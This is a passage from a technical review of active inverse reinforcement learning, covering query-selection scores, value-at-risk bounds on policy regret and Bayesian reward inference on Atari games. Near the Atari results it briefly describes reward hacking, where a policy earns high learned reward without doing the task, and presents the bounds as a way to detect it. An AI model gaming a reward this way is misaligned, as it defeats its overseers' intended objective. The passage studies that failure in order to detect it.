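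That conclusion looks too strong. Even with independent rewards, an action reveals something about the value of the states it leads to. Bajgar and colleagues later found that information gain beat random choice on a 7 × 7 grid with an independent reward in every state. The shortcut may also have contributed to the null result, since Lopes and colleagues used it in both grid experiments and took only 40 samples for 100 unknown rewards.

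### Averaging the policies first

Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*, use a score that sounds almost the same. They average the action probabilities over the posterior and then take the entropy of the result. The learner asks for a whole trajectory τ, so the score of a starting state $s_0$ adds up the entropies along the way:

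$$\alpha(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

At the junction, the averaged policy goes left with probability 0.44, straight on with 0.42 and right with 0.14. Its entropy is 1.44 bits. At a second junction, all three roads lead to the same place, so every reward sample gives each action a probability of one third. The averaged policy there has an entropy of 1.58 bits, the highest possible with three actions. But the bin entropy is zero, because for each action all five samples fall in the same interval.

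The averaged policy can be unpredictable for two reasons, and its entropy is the sum of both:

$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(\pi_i) + I(r;\, a)$$

The first term is the expert's randomness, which Mindermann and colleagues subtract and Kweon and colleagues leave in. The second is the EIG of a single answer. At the first junction the terms are 1.24 and 0.20 bits, so most of the score comes from the expert's randomness. At the second junction they are 1.58 and 0 bits, so all of it does.

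Bajgar and colleagues show that this can fail badly on their grid with the jail cell. All five actions are equally good there, so a Boltzmann expert picks each with probability 0.2. This gives an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions. The trajectory never leaves the cell, so every step adds another 2.32 bits. With trajectories cut off at 15 steps, the jail scores 35 bits, and no other starting state can score higher. The learner requests a demonstration from the jail and learns nothing from it. Its posterior and scores stay the same, so it requests the same demonstration again. In the experiments, it requested only demonstrations from the jail.

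The same problem can arise without a jail. A state with three equally good actions has an averaged-policy entropy of 1.58 bits, but a state where the learner doesn't know which of two actions is best and has ruled out the rest has only 1 bit. If the learner may ask about terminal states, where actions have no effect, it always prefers them. On the 7 × 7 grid, which had no jail, choosing states by averaged-policy entropy did better than choosing at random at first and then levelled off. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that by then much of the remaining entropy came from the expert's randomness.

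An appendix to *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also lists ambiguity between equally good actions as a key limitation of Lopes's method, with the jail as the example. But the reward samples all agree on the action probabilities in jail, so the bin entropy there is zero. The confusion is understandable, since the conclusion of Lopes's 2009 paper describes the score as the entropy of each action's posterior probability, which sounds more like the entropy of an averaged policy.

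Bin entropy does have trouble when actions are tied only under the true reward. In jail, the actions are tied under every possible reward, but two roads might lead to different places that happen to be worth the same. After many answers, the samples cluster tightly around a probability of 0.5, about half just below it and half just above. If $K$ is even, 0.5 is a boundary between two intervals, so the samples split between them and the score stays near 1 bit however many answers the learner collects. With $K = 11$, the middle interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55, so the score falls towards zero. Samples that cluster around any other boundary split in the same way, so whether the learner gets stuck can depend on an arbitrary choice of intervals.

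### A settled choice with unsettled probabilities

Bajgar and colleagues' better objection is that Lopes's method can query a state where the best action is already certain. Their example has two states with two actions each, and β = 2. In the settled state, action 1 gives a reward of 5 or 7 with equal probability and action 2 gives 1, so action 1 is certainly better. In the open state, each action independently gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so either could be better. Bajgar and colleagues report a score of 1.0 for the settled state and 0.860 for the open state. A learner that queries the state with the higher score therefore chooses the settled state, where the answer cannot improve its policy.

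In the open state, the actions are equal with probability 0.82, and each is better by 1 with probability 0.09. The expert's probability of choosing action 1 is therefore 0.5, 0.88 or 0.12, and the entropy of these three cases gives a score of 0.860 bits. In the settled state, action 1 is better by either 4 or 6, with equal probability, so the score is 1 bit.

But this calculation counts any two different probabilities as separate cases, whereas Lopes's method groups probabilities into intervals. With leads of 4 and 6 and β = 2, the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.99966 or 0.999994. Both are in the top interval unless there are at least 2,982 intervals. With 10 intervals, the number Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments, the settled state scores zero, the open state still scores 0.860, and the learner asks the right question. Using 3,000 intervals with a few hundred reward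 samples wouldn't be sensible, because almost every sample would have an interval to itself and most states would get nearly the same score.

The objection still holds when action 1 leads by less. Suppose its reward in the settled state is 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 5 or 7. Action 1 is still certainly better than action 2, whose reward is 1, but the expert now picks it with probability 0.73 or 0.95. These probabilities fall in different intervals when $K$ is 10, so the settled state scores 1 bit, more than the open state. The table compares the bin entropy with the other two measures, all in bits and for a single answer.

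| State | Bin entropy, K = 10 | Entropy of the averaged policy | EIG about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, action 1 leads by 4 or 6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Settled, action 1 leads by 0.5 or 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Open | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Two actions that are always equal | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The entropy of the averaged policy is higher for the open state than for either settled state, but it is just as high for a state where the actions are always equal. EIG ranks the open state only slightly above the settled states in this example, and the earlier example with leads of 0.5 and 3 shows that it can rank a settled choice higher. Bin entropy overrates the settled state for a different reason. It counts 0.73 and 0.95 as completely distinct, although one answer from the expert gives little evidence about which is correct.

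All of this assumes that the policies in step 2 are Boltzmann policies, which is how Bajgar and colleagues read the method. Lopes and colleagues don't say so or give a value for $K$. Their plots for the parabola show the mean and variance of the optimal action, which suggests that they computed the best action for each sample. If they did, every probability is 0 or 1 when one action is best, so the settled state scores zero regardless of the size of the lead, and the objection fails. With two actions, setting $K = 2$ has much the same effect.

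However, using best actions makes the problem with near-ties worse. If two roads are worth almost the same, one may be best under half the samples and the other under the rest. The score is then 1 bit, even if choosing the wrong road would barely reduce the reward. No choice of $K$ helps, because the probabilities are now at opposite ends of the range.

### Advice about many states at once

Answering questions about one state at a time takes the expert a lot of effort. In *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Odom and Natarajan instead let the expert give advice by naming actions to prefer and actions to avoid. For example, a driving instructor might say to brake at a yellow light and not to accelerate, but leave open whether to steer. Like Lopes and colleagues, Odom and Natarajan measure uncertainty about the policy because many rewards lead to the same policy.

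Their learner computes a single reward by linear programming and has no posterior. It scores a state by

$$U(s) = w\,F(s) + (1-w)\,G(s)$$

where $F$ is the entropy of the actions that the expert has demonstrated in that state, $G$ is the entropy of the Boltzmann policy for the learned reward, and $w$ sets the balance between them. For $F$, the learner adds a small count to every action, so that a state without demonstrations gets a high score.

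$G$ has the same weakness as Kweon and colleagues' score, but to a greater degree. It uses only one reward, so there are no samples to compare, the information term is zero, and all of $G$ is noise. $G$ is high wherever the learned reward makes several actions nearly equal. $F$ can detect missing or inconsistent demonstrations, but it stays high at a true tie, where a good expert keeps choosing different actions. It also misses consistent mistakes, since $F$ is low when a demonstrator always takes the same wrong turn.

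The first experiment used a small grid with obstacles, and the demonstrator acted at random in two key states. The table shows how often the learned policy reached the goal.

| Pieces of advice | Learner chooses the states | Random states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 9.9% |

Demonstrations alone gave 0.8%. Choosing the states worked better than picking them at random only with ten pieces of advice, and with fewer it did slightly worse.

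In a longer paper with the same title, Odom and Natarajan (2016) have the learner group states where the expert's demonstrated actions are similar. The learner scores each group by the average of its states' scores and asks for one piece of advice that covers the whole group. They tested this on the obstacle grid, a sailing task, two sets of traffic lights and a real drone whose demonstrations were wrong 40% of the time. Advice about groups improved the policy faster than advice about single states.

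Much of that gain probably comes from asking about groups, since one answer covers many states. In tests with single states, which isolate the effect of the score, the learner's choices did better than random ones as advice accumulated. How states are grouped also matters, because advice for a badly formed group is wrong for some of its states. On the obstacle grid, 94% of states were in a group with others that shared their best action, compared with 70% for the traffic lights. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert always gave correct advice.

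### Searching for the best action by elimination

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) starts with a finite set of candidate rewards and reduces each one to a hypothesis that lists only the best action in every state. If two rewards have the same best actions everywhere, the learner merges them. It uses a simpler model of the expert than the Boltzmann model, in which the expert picks the best action with a fixed probability, such as 0.9, no matter how much better that action is than the others. Moving a reward along an irrelevant direction therefore changes neither the hypotheses nor the predicted answers.

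For each state, a hypothesis $h$ gives an action +1 if it is best and −1 if it isn't. The learner weights these votes by the posterior probability $p(h)$ and finds the action with the most support:

$$W(s) = \max_a \sum_h p(h)\,h(s,a) = 2\,P(\text{the leading action is best}) - 1$$

The learner then asks about the state where $W$ is lowest. In Bajgar and colleagues' example, $W$ is 1 in the settled state, regardless of the lead, and 0.82 in the open state, so the learner asks about the open state. If all actions are equally good under every hypothesis, as in the jail, every action scores +1 under each hypothesis and $W$ is again 1.

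This rule depends only on the support for the leading action. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2011) had used the entropy of the votes, which also depends on how the other votes are spread. Suppose the leading action has half the support. If one rival has the other half, the entropy is 1 bit, and if nine rivals share it equally, the entropy is 2.58 bits. $W$ is zero in both cases. Melo and Lopes suggest that this is why their rule outperformed the entropy rule by more on problems with more actions.

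They also proved a bound on the number of questions, which they describe as the first for active IRL. In their main version, the learner sometimes departs from the lowest $W$. It groups together states that no hypothesis distinguishes, and calls two groups neighbours if only one hypothesis changes its best action between them. If the learner is fairly confident of different actions in two neighbouring groups, that one hypothesis must carry a good share of the probability, so the learner tests it by asking in one of the groups at random. If a chain of neighbours connects every pair of groups, and each state has a single best action, the learner identifies the right hypothesis with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

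$$t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

questions, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of hypotheses. The rate λ is higher when the expert is more reliable and when good questions are available.

The bound is attractive because it grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are two actions, the expert errs 10% of the time, the learner assumes an error rate of 20%, and the questions split the hypotheses well, so that λ is about 0.094. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 99 questions for 500 hypotheses and 180 for a million.

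The bound applies only if the learner overestimates the error rate. If it assumes exactly the right rate, λ is zero and the formula gives no finite number. Melo and Lopes used the right rate in their experiments, so their results don't test the bound. The learner still did well, finding the right hypothesis among 500 candidate rewards after about 10 questions in a driving task with 16,875 states, and after about 20 in a maze with 900 states. But the candidates always included the true reward, and picking it out of a list is much easier than finding it among all possible rewards.

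The neighbour condition also fails in the case that gave Lopes and colleagues their null result. If the reward can take any value in every state, every policy is a hypothesis, so four actions and 100 states give $4^{100}$ hypotheses. For any two states, many of these hypotheses have different best actions in the two. Even if the bound applied, the logarithm of the number of hypotheses would grow in proportion to the number of states, so the learner would lose the advantage of searching by elimination. Melo and Lopes accept this and expect active learning to help only negligibly in this case.

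Ties are another difficulty because the proof assumes one best action per state. For problems with ties, Melo and Lopes give a version that needs to find only one optimal action in each state, and it stops once the probability of having found one is high enough in every state. This threshold is easier to interpret than a level of bin entropy, but it still applies to the chance of picking a best action, not to the reward lost by picking a worse one.

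The rule for choosing questions has the same limitation. Suppose the hypotheses split evenly between two actions in each of two states. The wrong action lowers the value by 0.01 in the first state and by 10 in the second. $W$ is zero in both, so the learner has no reason to ask about the second state first. Melo and Lopes saw a mild form of this in their results on small random problems. Their method chose the correct action slightly more often than its rivals, but this had little effect on how well the learned policies performed.

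## Third view: measure how much value the learned policy could lose

The third view measures what a wrong action costs. For an apprentice policy π and a reward $R$, the expected value difference (EVD), or regret, is

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy under $R$, and $V^{\pi}_R$ is the value of π under the same reward, both averaged over the starting states. The true reward is unknown, so the learner can't compute its true EVD. But it can compute the EVD under each reward sample, and the results form a posterior distribution over the value it might be losing.

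### What cancels in the difference

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every policy's value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, and potential shaping lowers it by the average potential of the starting states, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$. Neither amount depends on the policy, so both drop out:

$$\Big(V^*_R + \tfrac{c}{1-\gamma} - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]\Big) - \Big(V^{\pi}_R + \tfrac{c}{1-\gamma} - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]\Big) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

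Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies the EVD by the same number. The table shows this for the delivery robot, with an apprentice that starts in the yard and stays there.

| Reward | Best value from the yard | Value of staying in the yard | EVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Add 5 | 59 | 50 | 9 |
| Potential shaping | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Double | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Pay 0.5 in the yard | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

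An apprentice that crosses to the dock and stays there has an EVD of zero under all five rewards, so it can ignore its uncertainty about which one is true.

Brown and Niekum point out that the EVD of a suboptimal policy could be any positive number because of the scaling. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, and require the L1 norm of $w$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, to equal 1.

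Fixing the norm of the reward weights sets the scale, but it makes the EVD depend again on constants added to the reward. If the robot's two features mark the dock and the yard, the original reward has weights (1, 0) and a norm of 1. Adding a constant 5 to the reward gives weights (6, 5) and a norm of 11. Dividing by 11 to restore a norm of 1 shrinks the EVD of staying in the yard from 9 to 0.82, although the two rewards imply the same behaviour. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) consider thresholds in raw reward units uninterpretable for this kind of reason, and divide the EVD by the difference in value between the best policy and a random one to get the normalised EVD (nEVD).

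### From reward samples to a bound

Brown and Niekum summarise the distribution of losses by its α-value-at-risk (α-VaR), a measure from finance. For a loss $Z$, it is the smallest number that $Z$ stays at or below with probability at least α:

$$\nu_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

If the 0.95-VaR of the EVD is 0.3, the posterior probability that the policy loses at most 0.3 is at least 95%. Bajgar and colleagues require essentially the same thing, that the posterior probability of a regret above ε be at most δ.

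The 0.95-VaR doesn't depend on how large the losses are in the worst 5% of cases. A policy with a 4% chance of losing 10 and no other risk has a 0.95-VaR of zero. Brown and Niekum mention conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst cases, as an alternative. For this policy, the average over the worst 5% of cases is 8.

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward samples by MCMC, keeping the L1 norm of the weights at 1.
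2. For each sample, compute the value of the best policy and the value of the apprentice policy, and subtract.
3. Sort the $N$ losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the loss at rank $k$, which is somewhat higher than $\alpha N$.

The loss at rank $\alpha N$ would be a fair estimate of the quantile, but it would be too low about half the time. If the samples are independent, each one falls below the true quantile with probability α, so the number that do has a binomial distribution. The loss at rank $k$, written $Y_k$, is too low only if at least $k$ samples fall below the quantile. Hence

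$$P(\nu_\alpha \le Y_k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

Brown and Niekum replace the binomial distribution with a normal one, which gives the rank directly for a desired confidence of $1-\delta$:

$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \Big\rceil$$

where $z_{1-\delta}$ is the standard normal quantile. With 1,000 samples, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this is 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss. Their binomial sum runs one term too far. By the exact formula, which Trinh and colleagues use, rank 961 gives about 94% confidence and rank 962 is the first to reach 95%. The difference hardly matters with so many samples.

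The probability α reflects the learner's uncertainty about the reward, which more computing can't reduce, while the confidence 1 − δ covers only the error from using a finite number of samples.

With too few samples, even the largest sampled loss isn't a safe upper bound on the VaR. All $N$ samples fall below the 0.95 quantile with probability $0.95^N$, which first drops below 0.05 at $N = 59$. Bounding the 0.99-VaR with the same confidence takes 299 samples. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces this use of ranked samples to Wilks in 1941.

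Fifty-nine samples is the minimum, and the largest of 59 values varies a lot from one set of samples to the next. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) shows by simulation that it falls between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles of the distribution in nine runs out of ten. With 1,000 samples, the 961st smallest value usually falls between the 95th and 97th percentiles, so the bound is much less likely to be needlessly high.

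All these figures assume independent samples, but successive MCMC samples resemble each other. If 1,000 samples carry only as much information about the quantile as 100 independent ones, the 961st loss gives roughly 70% confidence instead of 95%. To restore 95% confidence, the learner would need to use about the 990th loss, which corresponds to the 99th of 100 independent samples. If the samples carry less information than 59 independent ones, none of the sampled losses gives 95% confidence.

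Brown and Niekum run 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th, which leaves about 495 samples. Thinning the chain reduces the dependence between samples but doesn't measure how much remains. Doss (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, observes that researchers almost always report such quantiles without estimating their simulation error, and that this error is harder to estimate when samples are dependent. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) gives a practical way to estimate it from an effective sample size computed for the particular quantile. A learner could also use this effective sample size to choose its rank. These corrections don't help if the chain has missed a whole region of plausible rewards.

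### Guarantees that need no posterior

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already limited an apprentice's loss without any distribution over rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. An apprentice whose totals are close to the expert's therefore earns almost as much as the expert, whatever the weights are. With an L1 norm of at most 1,

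$$|V^{\pi_E} - V^{\pi}| = |w \cdot (\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi))| \le \lVert \mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi) \rVert_2$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Their algorithm looks for a mixture of policies that matches the expert's totals and may never find the right reward.

The learner has to estimate the expert's totals from $m$ demonstrated trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. Abbeel and Ng apply it to each of $k$ features and conclude that the apprentice comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if

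$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which an adversary chooses the weights that are worst for the apprentice compared with the expert. If the learner knows which features are good and which are bad, their apprentice can outperform the expert. When the other approximation errors are negligible, their condition on $m$ has 18 in place of $2k$, so it is weaker if there are more than nine features. Brown and Niekum rearrange it to obtain a bound for a given number of demonstrations:

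$$\varepsilon = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}}$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many demonstrations.

### The comparison on 200 grids

Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain. The learner did not know the terrain's rewards. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise, and γ was 0.9. Each demonstration was a 100-step trajectory from an optimal policy. The learner used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so that every bound applied to the same policy.

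| Bound, at 95% confidence | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Share of cases where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

By these figures, the Syed–Schapire bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which the 0.95-VaR bound reaches with one. The published numbers don't quite fit the formula. With eight features, the formula gives a bound of 102 for one demonstration and reaches 0.94 after about 11,800, which is still more than 10,000 times as many as the VaR bound needs.

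The numbers in the bottom row are also vacuous. Each cell has one kind of terrain and the L1 norm is 1, so the rewards of two cells can differ by at most 1, and no policy on these grids can lose more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The comparison shows that the older bound is useless with a handful of demonstrations, but not how good the new one is.

The comparison is also uneven because the bounds offer different kinds of guarantee. Syed and Schapire's bound is a frequentist worst-case guarantee, so it fails for at most 5% of possible sets of demonstrations, whatever the true weights are. The VaR bound depends on a prior and assumes a Boltzmann expert. If the prior gives the true reward very little probability, or the expert behaves differently from the model, the bound can fail far more than 5% of the time.

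The test matched the VaR bound's assumptions about both the prior and the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the set over which the learner's prior was uniform, and set β to 100 for perfect demonstrations. Under these conditions, a correctly computed 95% bound should hold about 95% of the time. The observed 98% therefore confirms that the computation works, but it is weak evidence about how well the bound would hold with human demonstrators.

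Some of the improvement, however, comes from using more information about the expert's behavior, rather than from stronger assumptions about the reward. The older bounds use only the expert's feature totals. Bayesian IRL also uses the expert's action in each state and where the other actions would have led. A single turn away from a patch of terrain can be strong evidence that the terrain has low reward, even though it barely changes the average totals.

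The VaR bound also compares the apprentice with the best policy, whereas Abbeel and Ng, like Syed and Schapire, compare it with the expert. The two comparisons were equivalent here because the expert was optimal. With a poor expert, an apprentice could match the demonstrations closely and still achieve much less value than the best policy.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the Hoeffding bounds too loose for practice and compute the VaR bound at each state to choose which questions to ask. But there are now better frequentist results than the bounds from the 2000s. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes maximum-likelihood methods that learn a distribution over trajectories whose squared distance from the expert's shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. This limits the loss under an unknown reward.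 A fairer test would compare the VaR bound with guarantees of this kind.

### Checking any policy

The VaR bound applies to any policy, including one unrelated to the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy on each grid and replaced the best action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 states. After one demonstration, the bounds failed more often as the policy got worse, except for the very conservative 0.99-VaR bound. After nine demonstrations, they held more than 95% of the time, even for the worst policies.

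Brown and Niekum ran a more realistic test in a driving simulator. The learner had to rank three policies after seeing one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. For comparison, they also computed a worst-case bound from feature totals. This bound puts all the weight on the feature whose total differs most between the policy and the demonstration.

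| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, aims for cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature bound ranks the safe driver last. The car is always in some lane but rarely in a collision, so a preference for one lane produces the largest difference in totals. The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly because the reward samples must fit the driver's choices. A driver who changes lanes freely but never hits a car probably cares more about avoiding collisions than about which lane to use.

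The bound can also improve a policy. In a small grid with white and red cells, one demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. The policy for the most likely reward took a shortcut through red cells. Brown and Niekum then changed one state's action at a time, always choosing the change that lowered the 0.99-VaR most. The final policy went around the red cells, as a precaution against rewards that penalize them heavily.

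### When the expert errs more often than β allows

The most serious weakness of the VaR bound is its dependence on β. Brown and Niekum tested the bound on the grids with demonstrators who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. With β set to 50, the bound was often below the true loss. With β above 1 and up to 10, it was highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case feature bound. A β of 50 was not an unusual choice, since earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

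This can happen with a single decision. Suppose one of two actions is better by 0.5, the learner starts with equal probability on each being the better one, and the only demonstration is a mistake. The learner adopts the wrong action, so its true loss is 0.5. At β = 50, the Boltzmann model makes the right choice $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as likely as the mistake. The posterior therefore gives almost no probability to the truth, and the 0.95-VaR is zero. At β = 5, the ratio is only 12 to 1. The posterior gives the truth 7.6%, which is more than 5%, so the 0.95-VaR is 0.5 and the bound holds.

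No value of β fits these demonstrators exactly, because they are equally likely to make a mistake whether it loses a little value or a lot. With four actions, one of them best, they choose each wrong action about one-seventeenth as often as the right one. A Boltzmann expert errs at that rate when the wrong action's value is 0.06 below the best action's at β = 50, or 0.28 below it at β = 10. The Boltzmann model underestimates how often larger mistakes occur, so a posterior based on it will distort the inferred reward to explain them.

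More data may not correct this quickly. Brown and Niekum remove repeated state–action pairs to keep frequently visited states from dominating the likelihood, so one mistake in a state counts as much as any number of correct choices there.

Choosing a low β is safer, but it widens the posterior and loosens the bound. At β = 0, the demonstrations have no effect. Brown and Niekum cite a method that estimates β from a large number of demonstrations of differing quality, but they leave open how to estimate it from a few. Until a learner can do that, it can't be more confident in the bound than it is in β.

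### Bounding return instead of regret on Atari games

Computing the EVD requires the best policy for every reward sample, which is quick to find on a small grid. On an Atari video game, however, standard Bayesian IRL took more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor to produce a single sample (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*). The paper's own method, Bayesian REX (Reward Extrapolation), samples rewards without computing any best policies.

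It learns from rankings of demonstrations instead of from individual actions. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along a trajectory, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ is

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

This formula contains no Q-values. To reduce the computation further, Brown and colleagues first train a neural network to reduce each game screen to 64 features, using tasks such as predicting the next screen or the time between two screens. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so $R(\tau) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau$, where $\Phi_\tau$ is the sum of the features along the trajectory. The learner computes each $\Phi_\tau$ once, and testing a new $w$ then takes a few multiplications. A laptop can draw 100,000 reward samples from 66 comparisons in about five minutes.

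Evaluating a policy takes just as little computation. The learner plays 100 episodes, averages the feature totals and multiplies the result by the weights of each reward sample to predict a return. It then takes the 5th percentile of these returns, which the paper calls the 0.05-VaR. This is a lower bound on the policy's return, so a low value means the policy could perform badly.

When there are few trajectories, ranked ones carry less information than optimal ones. On 6 × 6 grids, the policy loss was 0.42 with five ranked random trajectories and 0.03 for ordinary Bayesian IRL with five optimal trajectories. With 20 trajectories each, the losses were 0.006 and 0.009, respectively.

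On Atari, the learner received 12 mediocre demonstrations, ranked by their true game scores. Agents trained on the posterior's mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, they scored about 390, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The return bounds were less consistent, especially for policies that survive for a long time without playing.

| Game and policy | True score | Steps | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
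|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: best partly trained agent | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider: do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Breakout: weakest partly trained agent | 1.9 | 203 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout: do nothing | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout: agent trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370 |
| Seaquest: best partly trained agent | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
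| Seaquest: do nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,472 | 843 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing looks good by the mean but bad by the 5th percentile. This is the paper's best evidence that a bound can detect reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing the task. In Breakout, the bound ranks the excellent agent last. None of the demonstrations reached the top layers of bricks, so under the posterior, hitting them could be bad.

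In Seaquest, the bound fails outright. The mean predicted return per step is 0.025 both for the best agent and for doing nothing, so the learned reward mostly measured episode length. Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing lowered that policy's bound from 843 to −578. In Breakout, ranking one episode from the excellent agent and one from the idle agent raised the excellent agent's bound to 289 and lowered the idle agent's to −13.5.

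Part of the problem is that return, unlike EVD, changes when a constant is added to the reward. Adding $c$ to the reward for every step adds $cT$ to the return of a $T$-step episode. If all the demonstrations are equally long, $c$ cancels whenever two are compared, so the rankings don't determine it. An offset of 0.01 adds about 1,000 to the idle Seaquest policy's return but only 23 to the best agent's. Brown and colleagues also use a prior that requires the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return, because this helps when training an agent. The absolute level of the bound therefore depends partly on a convention.

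The two-action example from the first view shows that switching from regret to return brings back uncertainty that no demonstration can remove. After 100 choices, the learner is almost certain that action 1 is better, so the 0.95-VaR of its regret is zero. But the return from action 1 is $r_1$, which still has a standard deviation of 0.72 because the choices don't identify the sum of the two rewards. The mean of $r_1$ is 0.5, and its 5th percentile is −0.68. After 10,000 choices, the 5th percentile is still −0.66.

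Using regret would not have fixed every failure on Atari. In a game whose length depends on the player, adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best, and therefore regret. In Space Invaders, demonstrations of a player who hid or deliberately missed scored nothing, but received higher bounds than demonstrations that scored 210 and 315 and ended sooner. Comparing only the first 600 steps of each removed this error.

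The bounds also ranked two Beam Rider agents in the wrong order, and length can't explain the error because both ran for 2,000 steps. The agent trained on the learned reward scored 649 and had a bound of 38.1, while the agent trained on the true score got 2,135 and had a bound of 19.5. Using regret would not have changed which agent did better under each reward sample, because regret subtracts both returns from the same best value. An agent trained to maximise a learned reward will tend to find whatever that reward overvalues, so bounds from the same posterior are least trustworthy for the apprentice's own policy.

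A return bound also lacks a natural target. An EVD of zero means that no better policy exists, but a return of 25 could be close to the best possible or far below it. Trinh and colleagues' other measure, the improvement over a baseline policy, is a compromise, though the user must already understand how good the baseline is. The learner can subtract the baseline's return under each reward sample before taking the percentile. Any constant added to the reward then cancels if episodes have the same length, and the learner still doesn't have to find the best policy for every sample.

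## Choosing questions by the loss they could prevent

A learner can use the posterior over the EVD to work out how much value its policy may be losing. To choose a question, it also needs to know how much of that loss an answer would remove. Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which these two amounts differ. In a minor state, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to a major state. In the major state, one action gives 10 and the other −10, and both end the task. The learner knows the amounts but not which action gives which reward, and learning this for one state reveals nothing about the other. It starts in either state with equal probability and can ask an expert, who never errs in this example, for one action in one state.

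Whatever policy the learner adopts, its expected value is zero. The best policy earns 2 + 10γ from the minor state and 10 from the major one, so the expected regret is

$$\tfrac12(2+10\gamma) + \tfrac12\cdot 10 = 6+5\gamma$$

The expected regret before any question is 6 + 5γ, which Bajgar and colleagues mistakenly print as 6 + 10γ. An answer in the minor state reduces it to ½ · 10γ + ½ · 10 = 5 + 5γ, and an answer in the major state reduces it to ½ · 2 = 1. With γ = 0.9, asking in the minor state therefore lowers the regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking in the major state lowers it to 1.

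### Expected myopic gain

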